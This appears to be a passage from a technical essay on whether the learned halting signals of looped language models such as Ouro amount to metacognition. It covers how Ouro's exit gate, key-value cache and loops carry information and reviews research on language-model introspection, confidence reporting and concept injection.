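Artificial intelligence has its own theory of when to stop thinking. Russell and Wefald, in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), treat a computation as an action, worth taking if it is likely to improve what the system eventually does by more than it costs. If U(a) is the current estimate of how good action a is, and U′(a) is the estimate after the computation, then

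value of computation = E[max U′(a)] − max U(a) − cost

Suppose action A is worth 10 and action B seems to be worth 8. A computation has a 20% chance of raising the estimate for B to 13 and otherwise lowers it to 6.75. Ignoring the time it takes, the computation is worth 0.2 × (13 − 10) = 0.6, because the system would gain 3 by switching to B if the estimate rose. If the estimate could rise only to 9.5, the computation would be worth nothing, because the system would have a better estimate for B but would still choose A. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter from Russell and Wefald's book on the subject, lists two reasons not to compute: the gain doesn't justify the time, or the result can't make a difference.

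Most halting units learn something slightly different from Russell and Wefald's quantity, because their training measures how much the error falls rather than how much the chosen answer improves. Ouro's gate, for example, learns to continue when another loop makes the right word more probable, even if that word was already the top choice and the output would not change. The two values in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model come closer, since their reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, but they don't account for the extra computation. RecurTrace's yes-or-no label accounts for neither the extra computation nor the size of the gain.

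The theory also implies that an observer who is penalized for each glance should lower the evidence bound as time passes. When half the displays are noise, an observer who has seen nothing yet can expect to raise accuracy from 50% to 70% by continuing to a lead of two. If the count is tied after ten glances, the display is probably noise, and the observer can expect continuing to raise accuracy only to 58%. Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, tested this idea by varying the penalty for time.

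Metareasoning in this sense is "meta" only because the decision is about computation, and it doesn't require awareness or even an explicit calculation of the value of further computation. Training can give a halting unit a good stopping policy, just as practice can give a driver good braking habits. By this standard, the better halting units already do a limited form of metareasoning. Whether they also monitor themselves in the psychologist's sense is more contentious.

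### The thermostat objection

The case for calling learned halting metacognition is that the halting signal both depends on the network's own processing and controls it, which fits the usual definition.

Critics can answer that a thermostat also uses a measurement to switch something off. One reply is that a thermostat measures the room, not itself. Ansarinia and Cardoso-Leite compare PonderNet to a 1960 scheme called test-operate-test-exit, and the same reply applies to many cases of it. For example, someone hammering in a nail checks whether it is flush, strikes it and checks again, but they are checking the nail rather than themselves.

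This reply doesn't remove the objection, because many ordinary programs monitor their own computation. A standard way to find the square root of 2 is to start with a guess x, replace it with the average of x and 2/x, and repeat until the result hardly changes. Starting from 1, the program gets 1.5, 1.4167, 1.4142 and 1.4142 again, then stops. It checks its own progress and ends its own processing, but few people would call it metacognitive. A looped model with a convergence rule does much the same thing.

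A learned unit could estimate something it can't measure directly. The square-root program compares two numbers it already has, while a halting head has to infer from an unfinished state whether the answer is right or whether more steps would improve it. On bit-by-bit parity, for example, a good unit might detect signs of progress in the hidden state that successive outputs don't show. This possibility is probably the best answer to the thermostat comparison, but in the tests on Ouro, the gate did about as well as simple statistics of the kind the square-root program uses.

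### Input features and the network's own state

A halting unit might also respond to the input without any information about the processing. Graves's network may have done this when it paused at full stops. The halting signal would then be first-order, representing something about the task. A second-order signal would represent something about how the network is handling the task.

Kiani and Shadlen's experiment with replayed dots suggests a way to test whether a halting signal depends on more than the input, which is to keep the input the same and let the internal state vary. Sghaier and colleagues did something similar with noisy runs of the Tiny Recursive Model, and the model's halting head could often pick out the right answer to a puzzle. This is the clearest evidence that a halting signal can depend on the state of a particular run. The objection remains strong for gates nobody has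 tested this way.

A harder objection is that nothing in the network represents the signal as being about the network itself. A stopping rule can use an output of 0.9 without anything in the network linking that number to "my answer". Supporters can reply that Nelson and Narens require a model of the object level, not a concept of the self, and that a stricter requirement might exclude monkeys as well as networks.

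Kiani and Shadlen write that their mechanism removes the need for metacognitive explanations of how the monkeys monitored certainty, though they allow that a conscious sense of certainty might draw on the same signals. *Metacognition in human decision-making*, a 2012 review, nevertheless discusses their experiment as a study of decision confidence. Both sides can accept the same findings about the neurons while disagreeing about whether to call the process metacognition.

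### Confidence from the same evidence or from a second source

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, make the distinction more precise. In a first-order model, confidence comes from the same evidence as the choice. In their second-order model, a separate process assesses the choice using its own partly independent evidence and the answer the system gave.

Suppose a system must choose between "left" and "right", which are equally likely beforehand. The part that chooses has evidence that is correct 75% of the time, and it answers "right". A first-order confidence based on that evidence is 75%. It can never fall below 50%, because the system would then have chosen the other answer. Now suppose a second process also has independent evidence that is correct 90% of the time, and this evidence favours "left". Combining both sources of evidence gives odds of 3 × 1/9, or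 1 to 3, that "right" is correct, so the second process's confidence in the answer should be 25%, which means it has detected a probable error.

A halting unit usually reads the same hidden state as the output layer, so the first-order model is the natural starting assumption. But the state may contain information that the output layer doesn't use. On a task with two possible answers, a correctness head can be tested by reversing the answer whenever the head gives it less than a 50% chance of being right. Suppose the head gives such a low estimate on 20 questions out of 100, and 15 of those answers are wrong. Reversing all 20 corrects 15 answers and spoils five, a net gain of ten. Such a gain would show that the head had information about errors that the output layer didn't use. Training might make these gains rare, since the repeated block can use the same information to correct the answer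 on its next step.

### Reading meta-d′

Psychologists use meta-d′ to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) describes it as the established estimator of metacognitive sensitivity. Meta-d′ builds on d′, which measures how well an observer tells two kinds of input apart. If the internal evidence for each kind follows a bell curve with the same spread, d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. An unbiased observer with a d′ of 2 is right 84% of the time.

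Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal first-order observer would need to produce confidence ratings as informative as the ones observed. Suppose a network answers 84% of parity questions correctly, which corresponds to a d′ of 2. An ideal observer with that d′ would have confidence ratings with an AUROC of about 0.80, but the network's correctness head has an AUROC of only 0.66. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would match that, so the head's meta-d′ is 1. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.5, which means the head uses only part of the information that the answers reflect.

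A perfect first-order reading of the evidence would give a ratio of 1. A ratio above 1 would suggest that the head has information beyond the evidence behind the answer, as in the second-order model. The experimenter has to keep difficulty constant, because a mixture of easy and hard questions can raise the ratio by itself. The measure is also unfair to gates trained on the value of another step, because they are not trained to estimate correctness.

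### A test that would separate the two sides

The most useful experiment would combine Kiani and Shadlen's replayed dots with forced exits. An experimenter could run a network many times on the same 40-bit string, adding a little noise to the hidden state each time, and record the answer at every step up to the limit. Some runs might reach the right answer at step 30 and others at step 45, while a few might never reach it. The halting unit should stop at about the same step every time if it responds only to the string or its length, but its stopping step should vary with each run's progress if it monitors the computation.

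A convergence rule might pass that part, so the experimenter would then compare runs with the same output probabilities and the same latest changes in those probabilities. Simple rules based on the output can't distinguish which of these runs would benefit from continuing. If a halting signal could, it would contain information about the unfinished work that the output does not reveal. Supporters of the metacognitive reading should expect this result, and critics who regard the gate as another form of output confidence should not.

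Sghaier and colleagues' results bear on the first part of this test but leave the second open. Even a complete success would not satisfy a critic who requires the network to represent the signal as its own state. A network that used the same signal for another purpose, such as declining to answer or asking for help, could provide some evidence on that point, because the signal would then do more than control when the network stops.

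## Where the halting signal goes after the decision

A network can use its halting signal for something besides stopping only if the signal reaches a later part of the computation. A language model would need such a path to report on its own halting, because it would write the report after making the halting decisions. Whether the path exists depends on the architecture, and often on the program that runs the model.

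### One token through Ouro's released code

To process a token, such as the last one in a prompt, Ouro-1.4B looks up the token's initial state, a list of 2,048 numbers. In the first loop, it passes this state through 24 layers and rescales the result. The exit gate and the next loop both take this rescaled state as input. The same happens after every loop, except that no loop follows the fourth.

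```
h0 → [24 layers] → h1 → [24 layers] → h2 → [24 layers] → h3 → [24 layers] → h4
                    |                  |                  |                  |
gate value         0.2                0.5                0.8             (ignored)
running total      0.2                0.6                0.92               1
```

In *modeling ouro*, the released file that defines the model, the program runs all four loops before it uses any gate value. It then applies the exit threshold to the running totals and passes the chosen loop's state (h2 at a threshold of 0.5, h3 at 0.9) to the output head, which scores the possible next words. As Pagadala points out, this saves no computation. The exit depth is only the number of the loop whose state the program uses.

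With the default settings, the gate in ByteDance's *Ouro-1.4B* doesn't affect the output. The model card gives a default threshold of 1.0, which always selects the last loop. According to the card, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models quickly, also doesn't support adaptive exit. The released code has an option to average the word scores of all four loops, weighted by exit probability, but the code checks for a threshold first, so by default the option has no effect during generation.

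No layer takes the gate value as input, so the next loop receives the state without it. After the fourth loop, the program returns the word scores and discards the gate values and the exit depth. An engineer can still get the gate values by calling the inner part of the model directly.

The model computes the next token from the chosen word and from stored information about earlier tokens. The threshold doesn't affect that stored information, so the decision can influence later computation only by changing the word. If h2 favours "Rome" and h4 favours "Paris", the choice of loop determines the model's next input. When the program always takes the most probable word and all the loops favour the same one, the decision changes neither the text nor the later computation. Olszowiec and colleagues found that Ouro's top choice is already final after the first loop for most generated tokens, so this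 is the usual case under that rule.

### Designs that leave more of a trace, or less

In Adaptive Computation Time, the halting values weight the state carried to the next item, so changing one changes the state the network starts that item with. The network doesn't receive the values as input, but it could learn to count its steps on each item, because Graves's flag marks the first one. One entry of the state could reset whenever the flag appears and rise by one at each step.

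Suppose this entry is 1, 2 and 3 over three steps. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the next item receives a count of 2.3. Averaging makes the count ambiguous, because 1.8 could come from two steps with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, or from three with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If training moves all the weight to the last step, as Graves expected, the next item receives the exact count, but the early halting values are then all close to zero and add no information. Training would favour such a counter only if the count helped with later items.

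AdaPonderLM and the main version of Mixture-of-Recursions leave a similar trace, because they multiply the update to the token's state by the gate value or router score. Later layers receive the product, so to recover the signal they would have to distinguish a small gate value or score from a small update.

PonderNet's halting unit only selects a step. On the parity task, the network outputs the answer from that step and stops processing the input, so no later computation could use the signal.

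With Geiping and colleagues' KL rule, the halting signal never enters the network, because the program computes the divergence from decoded predictions. At later tokens, the network could at most detect the signal indirectly, from the word produced or from the depth at which the stored information about the earlier token ends.

### What the cache keeps

That stored information is the key-value cache. At each layer, every token produces a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. The model compares a later token's query with the earlier keys, turns the match scores into weights and takes a weighted average of the values. It caches the keys and values to avoid recomputing them for each new token. For each token, Ouro's released code keeps a separate key-value pair for every layer in every loop. Ouro-1.4B has 24 layers and 4 loops, which makes 96 pairs, or about 390,000 numbers per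 token. A token in its third loop reads only the third-loop entries of earlier tokens.

These entries contain almost everything needed to work out the gate's values. The first layer of loop 2 computes its keys and values from h1, which the gate also uses to compute its first value. Apart from a rescaling and the gate's final sigmoid, the keys, the values and the gate value are all weighted sums of the 2,048 numbers in h1. A later token could therefore in principle recover the first gate value from the loop-2 entries, the second from the loop-3 entries and the third from the loop-4 entries.

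The cached numbers for a token don't determine its exit depth, which also depends on the threshold. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the exit from loop 2 to loop 3 but leaves every cached number for that token unchanged.

A program that actually stops early changes the cache. If a token exits at loop 2, it has no cache entries for loops 3 and 4, and a later token that runs longer may need them. *River-LLM* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary transformers that skip their last layers, and calls it KV cache absence. Engineers fill or hide the gap in several ways, which differ in what they reveal about exit depth.

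| Cache policy | Entries for a token that exits at loop 2 of 4 | Trace of the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Run every loop anyway | Loops 1 to 4 | None |
| Compute missing entries when needed | Loops 1 and 2, then the rest on demand | None visible to later tokens |
| Hide the token in deeper loops | Loops 1 and 2 | The token is missing from loops 3 and 4 |
| Reuse the deepest entry | Loops 1 and 2, with loop 2 standing in for 3 and 4 | Loops 2, 3 and 4 look identical |
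| Keep one slot and overwrite it | Loop 2 only | Whatever distinguishes a loop-2 state from others |

*T-LoopFormer* (2026) hides exited tokens from attention. Leaving their slots empty would not work, because a key made of zeros gets a match score of zero, which attention converts into a positive weight. Next to a single real token with a score of 2, an empty slot would receive about 12% of the attention. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) describes a similar policy for Mixture-of-Recursions, in which only tokens sent to a given loop store entries there. The gaps then show a token's exit depth, but only to tokens that run deep enough. A later token that stops at loop 2 has access to the same entries from an earlier token whether that token stopped at loop 2 or went on to loop 4.

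When a token exits early, Moosa and colleagues reuse the entry from the last loop it completed. If it exits after loop 2, later tokens read the same entry for loops 2, 3 and 4, and the network could detect the exit by comparing what it reads in successive loops. But a token that ran all four loops and stopped changing after the second would leave nearly the same pattern, so the network could easily confuse the two.

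*Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* proposes saving memory with a single cache slot that is overwritten at each loop, so later tokens get the most recent state whatever its depth. Exit depth can then be decoded only if states from different loops are distinguishable. In Ouro they probably are, at least for the first and last loops. Zhu and colleagues ran all four loops but kept the entries from only one during generation. Keeping the last loop's entries gave a GSM8K score of 78.85%, compared with 78.92% for the full cache, while keeping only the first loop's gave 18.73%. Entries from loops 1 and 4 are evidently far from interchangeable, so a small classifier trained on the cache could probably tell them apart. Loops 3 and 4 might be much harder to distinguish.

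Keeping only the last loop's entries also removes most of the information needed to reconstruct the gate. Computing the running totals at a later token would require all three gate values. The loop-4 entries come from h3, which gives the third value, but the program has discarded the entries made directly from h1 and h2.

When a looped model's states make a small cache safe, the cache also tends to hold little information about exit depth. According to *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (2026), a model trained with separate entries for each loop can switch to last-loop entries without a mismatch only if its state converges to a fixed point, where further loops change nothing. Tokens that stop after eight and twelve loops then leave almost the same entry. Not every looped model meets this condition. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) reports that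 sharing entries between loops in Parcae-1.3B shifted the states of all tokens in the same way, and that the model converged to different fixed points and gave worse results.

### What survives from one loop to the next

Reconstructing Ouro's running totals at a later token would also be difficult because the model would read the three gate values in three different loops and would have to retain what it read in loop 2 until loop 4.

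Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, measured what carries over between loops in Ouro-2.6B and in Geiping and colleagues' Huginn. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here shows how much each number in a later state changes when each number in an earlier state changes slightly. Wang and Reid averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, used the average to project a state forward to the end of a loop, and decoded the result into words. This can reveal a concept that the model is using but has not output.

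One prompt asked for the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In Ouro's first loop, the lens showed words such as "footwear", and in the second it showed "Italy", which the prompt never mentions. Loop 3 also represented Italy, but projecting loop 2's state across the boundary between the loops did not carry the concept into loop 3. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop converts its result into a state close to the predicted word, and the next loop computes the concept again.

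Their interventions support this. When they removed the direction for one relevant concept from the states in loop 2, all 42 correct answers stayed correct, because later loops restored what was missing. When they removed the ten directions that best described the state, later loops could not repair the broader loss, and only 6 of the 42 answers stayed correct.

In Huginn, the answer to an easy question stays readable from the second or third loop to the sixteenth. Huginn receives the encoded prompt again at every loop, and Wang and Reid describe the state as having a memory of about two loops, with the prompt continually regenerating the rest. When they stopped supplying the prompt at loop 8, the hidden answer's median rank among all possible words fell from 11 to 2,749 within one loop, and then to chance. When they replaced the encoded prompt with another, even as late as loop 12, the final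 answer changed to fit the new prompt in all 30 tests.

This matters for halting because a later loop can recompute "Italy" from the prompt more easily than it can recover how the computation went. To recover the gate's output of 0.2 after loop 1, the model would have to carry that value forward or repeat the earlier computation. Huginn's training discourages carrying it forward. Olszowiec and colleagues explain that Huginn starts its loops from random noise and learns to reach the same prediction from any starting point and at any sufficient depth. That would be harder if its state depended strongly on how many loops it had already run.

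The evidence on this point is indirect because Wang and Reid tracked concepts that correspond to single words and did not test for gate values. Their lens also can't detect information that doesn't affect the upcoming word, which could include a step count. Because they studied only one trained model of each type, they can't separate the effects of architecture from those of training.

Wang and Reid also tested whether the models could name a concept that an experimenter had inserted into their states. Ouro gave the inserted concept as its top answer in 31% of cases. In Huginn, none of 97 inserted concepts reached the top 100 words. But when they replaced a concept that Huginn was already about to name, the replacement appeared among its top five words 98% of the time. The difference between the models may come from Ouro's training, which applies the output head to the state after every loop.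 Ouro can therefore sometimes put an unexpected state into words. But the inserted concepts already had words, and nothing in Ouro's training connects a gate value of 0.5 with a word for it.

### Three sources for a report

If a looped model wrote "that took me two loops", the statement could come from the gate's value, from the hidden state that the gate reads, or from a step count that outside software put in the prompt.

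Suppose an engineer adds 2 to the gate's bias in Ouro and changes nothing else. In the example, the first gate value rises from 0.2 to 0.65, so with a threshold of 0.5 the exit moves from loop 2 to loop 1. The hidden states for that token don't change.

- A report based on the gate's value would change. Ouro's released code has no path for such a report.
- A report based on the hidden state would stay the same, unless the new exit had changed a word in the text. The path exists, because later tokens can read cached entries computed from that state. The report could agree well with an unaltered gate, but the two would then have a common cause, and the model would not be reporting the halting signal itself.
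- A report based on a written step count would change from two to one, because the software would record the new exit depth.

The third kind of report is easy to build. A program could work out the exit depth from the inner model's gate values and add a line such as "previous answer: loop 2" to the next prompt. This could be useful, because the model might treat a high loop count as a sign of a hard question, much as Koriat's subjects judged difficulty from their own study time.

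Reporting a loop count that the software wrote into the prompt still would not be introspection, because the model would learn the count by reading. A different model given the same prompt could report it just as accurately, and if the software wrote "loop 3" by mistake, the model would repeat the mistake. The model would therefore lack privileged access, which is knowledge of its internal state that an observer could not get from its inputs and outputs alone. With Ouro's released code, the count would also be a misleading measure of computation, because "two loops" would refer to an answer that the program selected after running four.

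### Feeding the signal back

The rest of the network could use the halting signal only if the design fed it into later computation. The gate value could be an extra input to the next loop, or the program could add a vector for the exit depth to the next token's state. The exit depth can't help the token it belongs to, because it isn't known until that token's computation ends.

The signal would also have to persist across loops. In Ouro, a value supplied once in loop 1 might be lost at the next loop boundary, and in Huginn it might fade after about two loops. Supplying it again at every loop, as Huginn does with the prompt, would avoid relying on the state to carry it.

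Training would then have to reward the model for using the halting signal. In the second stage of Ouro's gate training, Zhu and colleagues froze the language model, so its layers could not have adapted to the gate's new values even if they had received them. Training a model to use its exit depth would be easier if it actually stopped early while generating text, but this is difficult in practice. When Zhu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on Ouro, the fast generation software could run only a fixed number of loops, so they ran all four and simulated early exits. They generated text from the last loop but computed the training loss from an earlier one, and performance did not improve.

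Graves's design already meets part of this specification, because its halting values affect the state carried forward and gradients pass through them during training. However, it has no separate input for the signal.

A program would supply the vector for exit depth, as it would the step count in the prompt, but the vector would not appear in the text, so someone could not learn the exit depth by reading the transcript. A model that reported the depth correctly would have privileged access in the sense used here. A critic could fairly object that the engineer's wiring had done the monitoring and the model had only learned to name the result. Nelson and Narens's framework is less strict, because it requires information to flow from the object level to the meta level but does not rule out a built-in channel.

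## Whether a language model can report its halting signal

Later tokens in Ouro can read stored states that contain almost everything needed to compute the exit gate's values. It is harder to establish whether the model can put any of this information into words. A model trained on human writing will produce sentences such as "I found that hard" whether or not anything in its computation corresponds to them, so judging such a sentence requires a standard for what counts as a report of an internal state.

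### Four criteria applied to "I found that hard"

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets four criteria for an introspective report. The description must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have produced a different description. The state must influence the description internally, not through text the model has already written. The report must also come from a metacognitive representation, meaning that the model must represent the fact about its own state rather than translate the state directly into language.

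If a looped model answers a question and adds "I found that hard", an experimenter can test the claim only after choosing a measurement of "hard", and different measurements can give different results. When the model predicts a digit of a random ID, for example, its confidence is low but one step is enough, so "hard" fits the confidence but not the number of steps. An answer of 50 tokens also has 50 exit depths, so an experimenter who uses depth has to decide whether "hard" refers to the average, the maximum or the depth at one crucial token.

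A sentence that Ouro writes about its progress could depend on the hidden states that feed the halting gate but not on the gate's value. It might then be a grounded report of slow progress without being a report of the halting signal. A model might also call a seven-digit multiplication hard because of how the problem looks, and it would then write the same sentence however the computation had gone.

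The internality criterion excludes reports that a model infers from the transcript. A model that has just written three false starts can infer from them that the question caused trouble, but any other reader could infer the same.

Lindsey illustrates the last criterion with a thought experiment. An experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it towards saying "love". The model begins with an ordinary opening, "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it say "love" next, although no part of the model had registered a thought about love beforehand. Unfinished computation could push a looped model towards saying "hard" in the same way. Lindsey's partial remedy is to ask questions whose answers need a further step of reasoning. For example, an experimenter could ask which of two earlier questions was harder, because slow progress on the second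 has no obvious tendency to produce the word "second". Lindsey acknowledges that his own experiments give only indirect evidence on this criterion.

### A weaker causal standard

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. They drop the requirement that the influence stay internal.

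Comșa and Shanahan's positive example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 has no direct access to this setting. Comșa and Shanahan asked it to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love and answered "high". They count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the answer through the sentence. They offer it as an illustration and note that the model's answers were not always right.

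Comsa and Shanahan describe a case that they don't count as introspection. Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then claimed that its creative process had included reading the poem aloud several times. They think the most plausible explanation is that the model was imitating human authors, and that its description had no relevant link to the computation that produced the poem.

By this standard, "I found that hard" could count even if the model inferred it from its own false starts, as long as difficulty in the computation had caused those false starts. Koriat's subjects judged difficulty in a similar way, from the effort they had made. The sentence would not count if the model produced it only because it had learned that people say such things after long multiplications.

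Under Comșa and Shanahan's weaker standard, a report can be introspective even if the model has no privileged access to its own state. Another model might guess the temperature from the elephant sentence just as well. Lindsey's stricter standard is more interesting for a halting signal, because the signal does not appear in the text.

### The nearest tests on looped models

Nobody appears to have asked a looped model how many loops it used and compared the answer with its exit depth. Three searches of the preprint server arXiv for work on whether looped or depth-recurrent models can report loops used, difficulty or confidence found no such test. The searches did not cover the wider web, news or forums, or the related question of whether ordinary models can predict the length of their own written reasoning.

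Chen, Liu and Shao (2026), in *Loop as a Bridge*, came closest to testing this when they applied Lindsey's concept injection method to Ouro. For each of 50 concepts, they computed the difference between the model's hidden state for that concept and its average state for 100 other concepts. They added this difference to the states during one loop, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. They ran the models with one to eight loops and tried injecting in each loop. The models detected and named concepts mainly when the injection came in the final loop.

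This makes it less likely that a model can report its halting signal, because the gate values that matter come from earlier loops. It also fits Wang and Reid's finding that Ouro's later loops recompute much of what earlier ones contained. But the result is about injected concepts rather than halting signals. An injection in the final loop is also close to the output, where the model can most easily translate it directly into a word, so success there is weak evidence of introspection by Lindsey's last criterion.

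Chen and colleagues also asked Ouro to judge whether worked solutions to mathematics problems were right. They compared its verdicts with those of a linear probe, a simple classifier they trained on Ouro's hidden states. With more loops, Ouro's verdicts became more accurate while the probe's slowly became less accurate, so the gap between them narrowed. Chen and colleagues call this self-verification, but a different model had written the solutions. The experiment measures how well Ouro can put a judgement into words, which is only part of assessing its own work.

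In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) looked in Ouro's hidden states for information about whether its answers would be right. A probe on the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether the eventual answer to a logic puzzle would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token confidence. Some of the probe's predictive power came from the difficulty of the question. On a further 1,164 questions, token confidence combined with simple features of the question did about as well as the probe. But when Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time.

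Ouro's states therefore contain some advance information about success. However, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens predicted success about as well as the probe, so much of that information is also in the text. Kirin does not claim that Ouro uses this information, and giving extra loops to the questions the probe marked as hard did not improve the answers.

### Stated confidence in ordinary models

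Far more evidence exists about ordinary language models, most of it about confidence. The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The entropy of their output probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than these percentages do. So the models' computations contain information about likely errors that their stated confidence mostly omits.

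An experimenter can also ask a model to express its confidence by choosing a phrase. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers showed each model a four-option question and the model's own earlier answer, then had it choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Earlier studies summarised in *Don't Ask* (2026) found that when models have to give a number instead, their stated confidence clusters in a narrow, high range and agrees only weakly to moderately with their own token probabilities. But the number is more than a noisy copy of those probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites evidence that representations stored near the answer explain variation in stated confidence that token probabilities do not.

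Results also depend on how the experimenter asks. *Not One Belief* (2026) compares stated confidence with P(True), the probability that a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. In the same dialogues, P(True) was good at ranking right answers above wrong ones and changed mainly when someone contradicted the model. Stated confidence changed mostly with the number of turns, an effect found mainly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B. A model's reports of difficulty could depend just as much on how the question is asked.

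According to *Don't Ask*, earlier work found that a model computes its stated confidence from a representation that forms while it generates the answer and persists until someone asks how confident it is. A looped model could report difficulty in the same way, because its gate values come from states at those same answer tokens. But confidence in an answer is different from the value of running another step, so even perfectly calibrated stated confidence would not show that a model can report its halting signal.

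### Reports of planted changes

Confidence is hard to use in research on introspection because the experimenter doesn't know what the right report would be. Concept injection avoids this problem because the experimenter knows what was added and where. Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject thoughts into their activations, and then did so on some trials. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, and Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail.

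Another of his experiments is more relevant to "I found that hard", because it concerns earlier output. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model described it as an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model described it as intended, so its answer depended on earlier activations as well as on the text. A looped model would need a similar link to its earlier activations to report how hard an answer had been.

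Ferrara found nothing comparable in eight open models. He altered parts of their computation, asked whether anything had changed, and compared the replies with those from sham runs, in which he altered nothing. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the replies distinguished altered runs from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. A linear probe on the same activations detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, so the activations contained the information but it did not reach the reply.

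One of his models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, always gave the same yes-or-no reply, but with lower confidence after an alteration (AUROC 0.647). The alteration may simply have disturbed the computation and made every output less certain. Still, a yes-or-no question could miss a weak signal, so the result is a reason to ask a looped model to rate difficulty on a scale.

### Privileged access and mere unusualness

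Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even the positive results show less than they seem to. To count a report as introspection, they require privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states in ways that nobody could recover from the input alone. They also require second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own processing.

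Singh and colleagues apply the first requirement to self-report classification, in which researchers derive a label for each text from the model's own hidden states, show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label new texts. Success does not necessarily show that the model has access to its hidden states. In one such task, a simple classifier matched or beat the model using only input embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each token before any layer runs. In a related task, Singh and colleagues replaced the original labels with ones from an arbitrary direction in the hidden states, unrelated to the meaning of the texts. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

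Another task asked models to classify the strength of their own conflicting beliefs, for example when a text contradicts a fact they have learned. On one version with three possible labels, Llama-3-70B scored 46% and Gemma-3-27B 48%. Classifiers that received only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 57%. The same objection applies to difficulty ratings. If a classifier can predict exit depth from the question as well as the model's own rating does, the rating is not evidence that the model has access to its halting signal.

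Concept injection meets the privileged-access requirement because the text doesn't reveal whether an injection took place. Singh and colleagues ask whether the models' reports track "someone altered my state" or only "my state is unusual", which are true on exactly the same trials in Lindsey's experiment. To separate the two, they added trials with no injection, in which the prompt insisted that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often classified these trials as injections too. Even when the models could choose "the prompt was manipulated", they didn't reliably distinguish these trials from injections.

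This may show only that the models misidentified the cause of an unusual state. Someone who is told to obsess about sushi and then reports an intrusive thought about sushi is right about the thought, even if wrong about its source. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could genuinely monitor its states without identifying their source. Their deeper objection is that detection doesn't require monitoring. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state was too large would detect many injections without representing the state as a state.

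### Locating an injection

A model with a general sensitivity to irregularity could detect a change without being able to locate it. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a task that requires the model to do both. The prompt contains ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept at one of them or leave all ten alone, and the model must name the position or answer "none". They read the answer from the scores for the first output token, so the model can't use anything it has written.

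| Model | Names the right position after an injection | Answers "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the positions would give 10%. Zou and colleagues traced the reports to two sets of attention heads, which are parts of a layer that each compute their own attention weights. A set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, unrelated to exit gates, influences whether the model reports a position at all. One or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which position it reports. In one test, Zou and colleagues set the gate heads' outputs to those from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs to those from an injection at another. The models reported the router heads' position on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position on 3% to 5%.

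Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection. They say it meets Lindsey's criteria for introspective access if the report depends on the internal change, doesn't pass through the model's text and isn't a direct translation of the change. Their task supports this argument quite well, because an injected concept such as "sushi" has no natural connection to an answer such as "6". But a mechanism that only found the most disturbed position would also succeed at the task, so success doesn't establish the second-order representation that Singh and colleagues require.

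As a control, Zou and colleagues injected random directions of the same size, and localisation stayed below chance. This counts against a mechanism that responds to any large change, but the evidence is limited because, as Ferrara points out, a random direction usually disturbs the computation less than a meaningful one of the same size.

Zou and colleagues probably found an effect where Ferrara found none because they chose their interventions differently. They tuned the layer and strength for each model and kept the 300 concepts that the model located best. Ferrara deliberately avoided adjusting his interventions until they produced an effect. Models may be able to report a favourable subset of internal changes and very few others. Nobody selected Ouro's halting signal for being easy to report, so Ferrara's result is probably the better guide for a model that hasn't been trained to report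 it.

### Models trained to report on themselves

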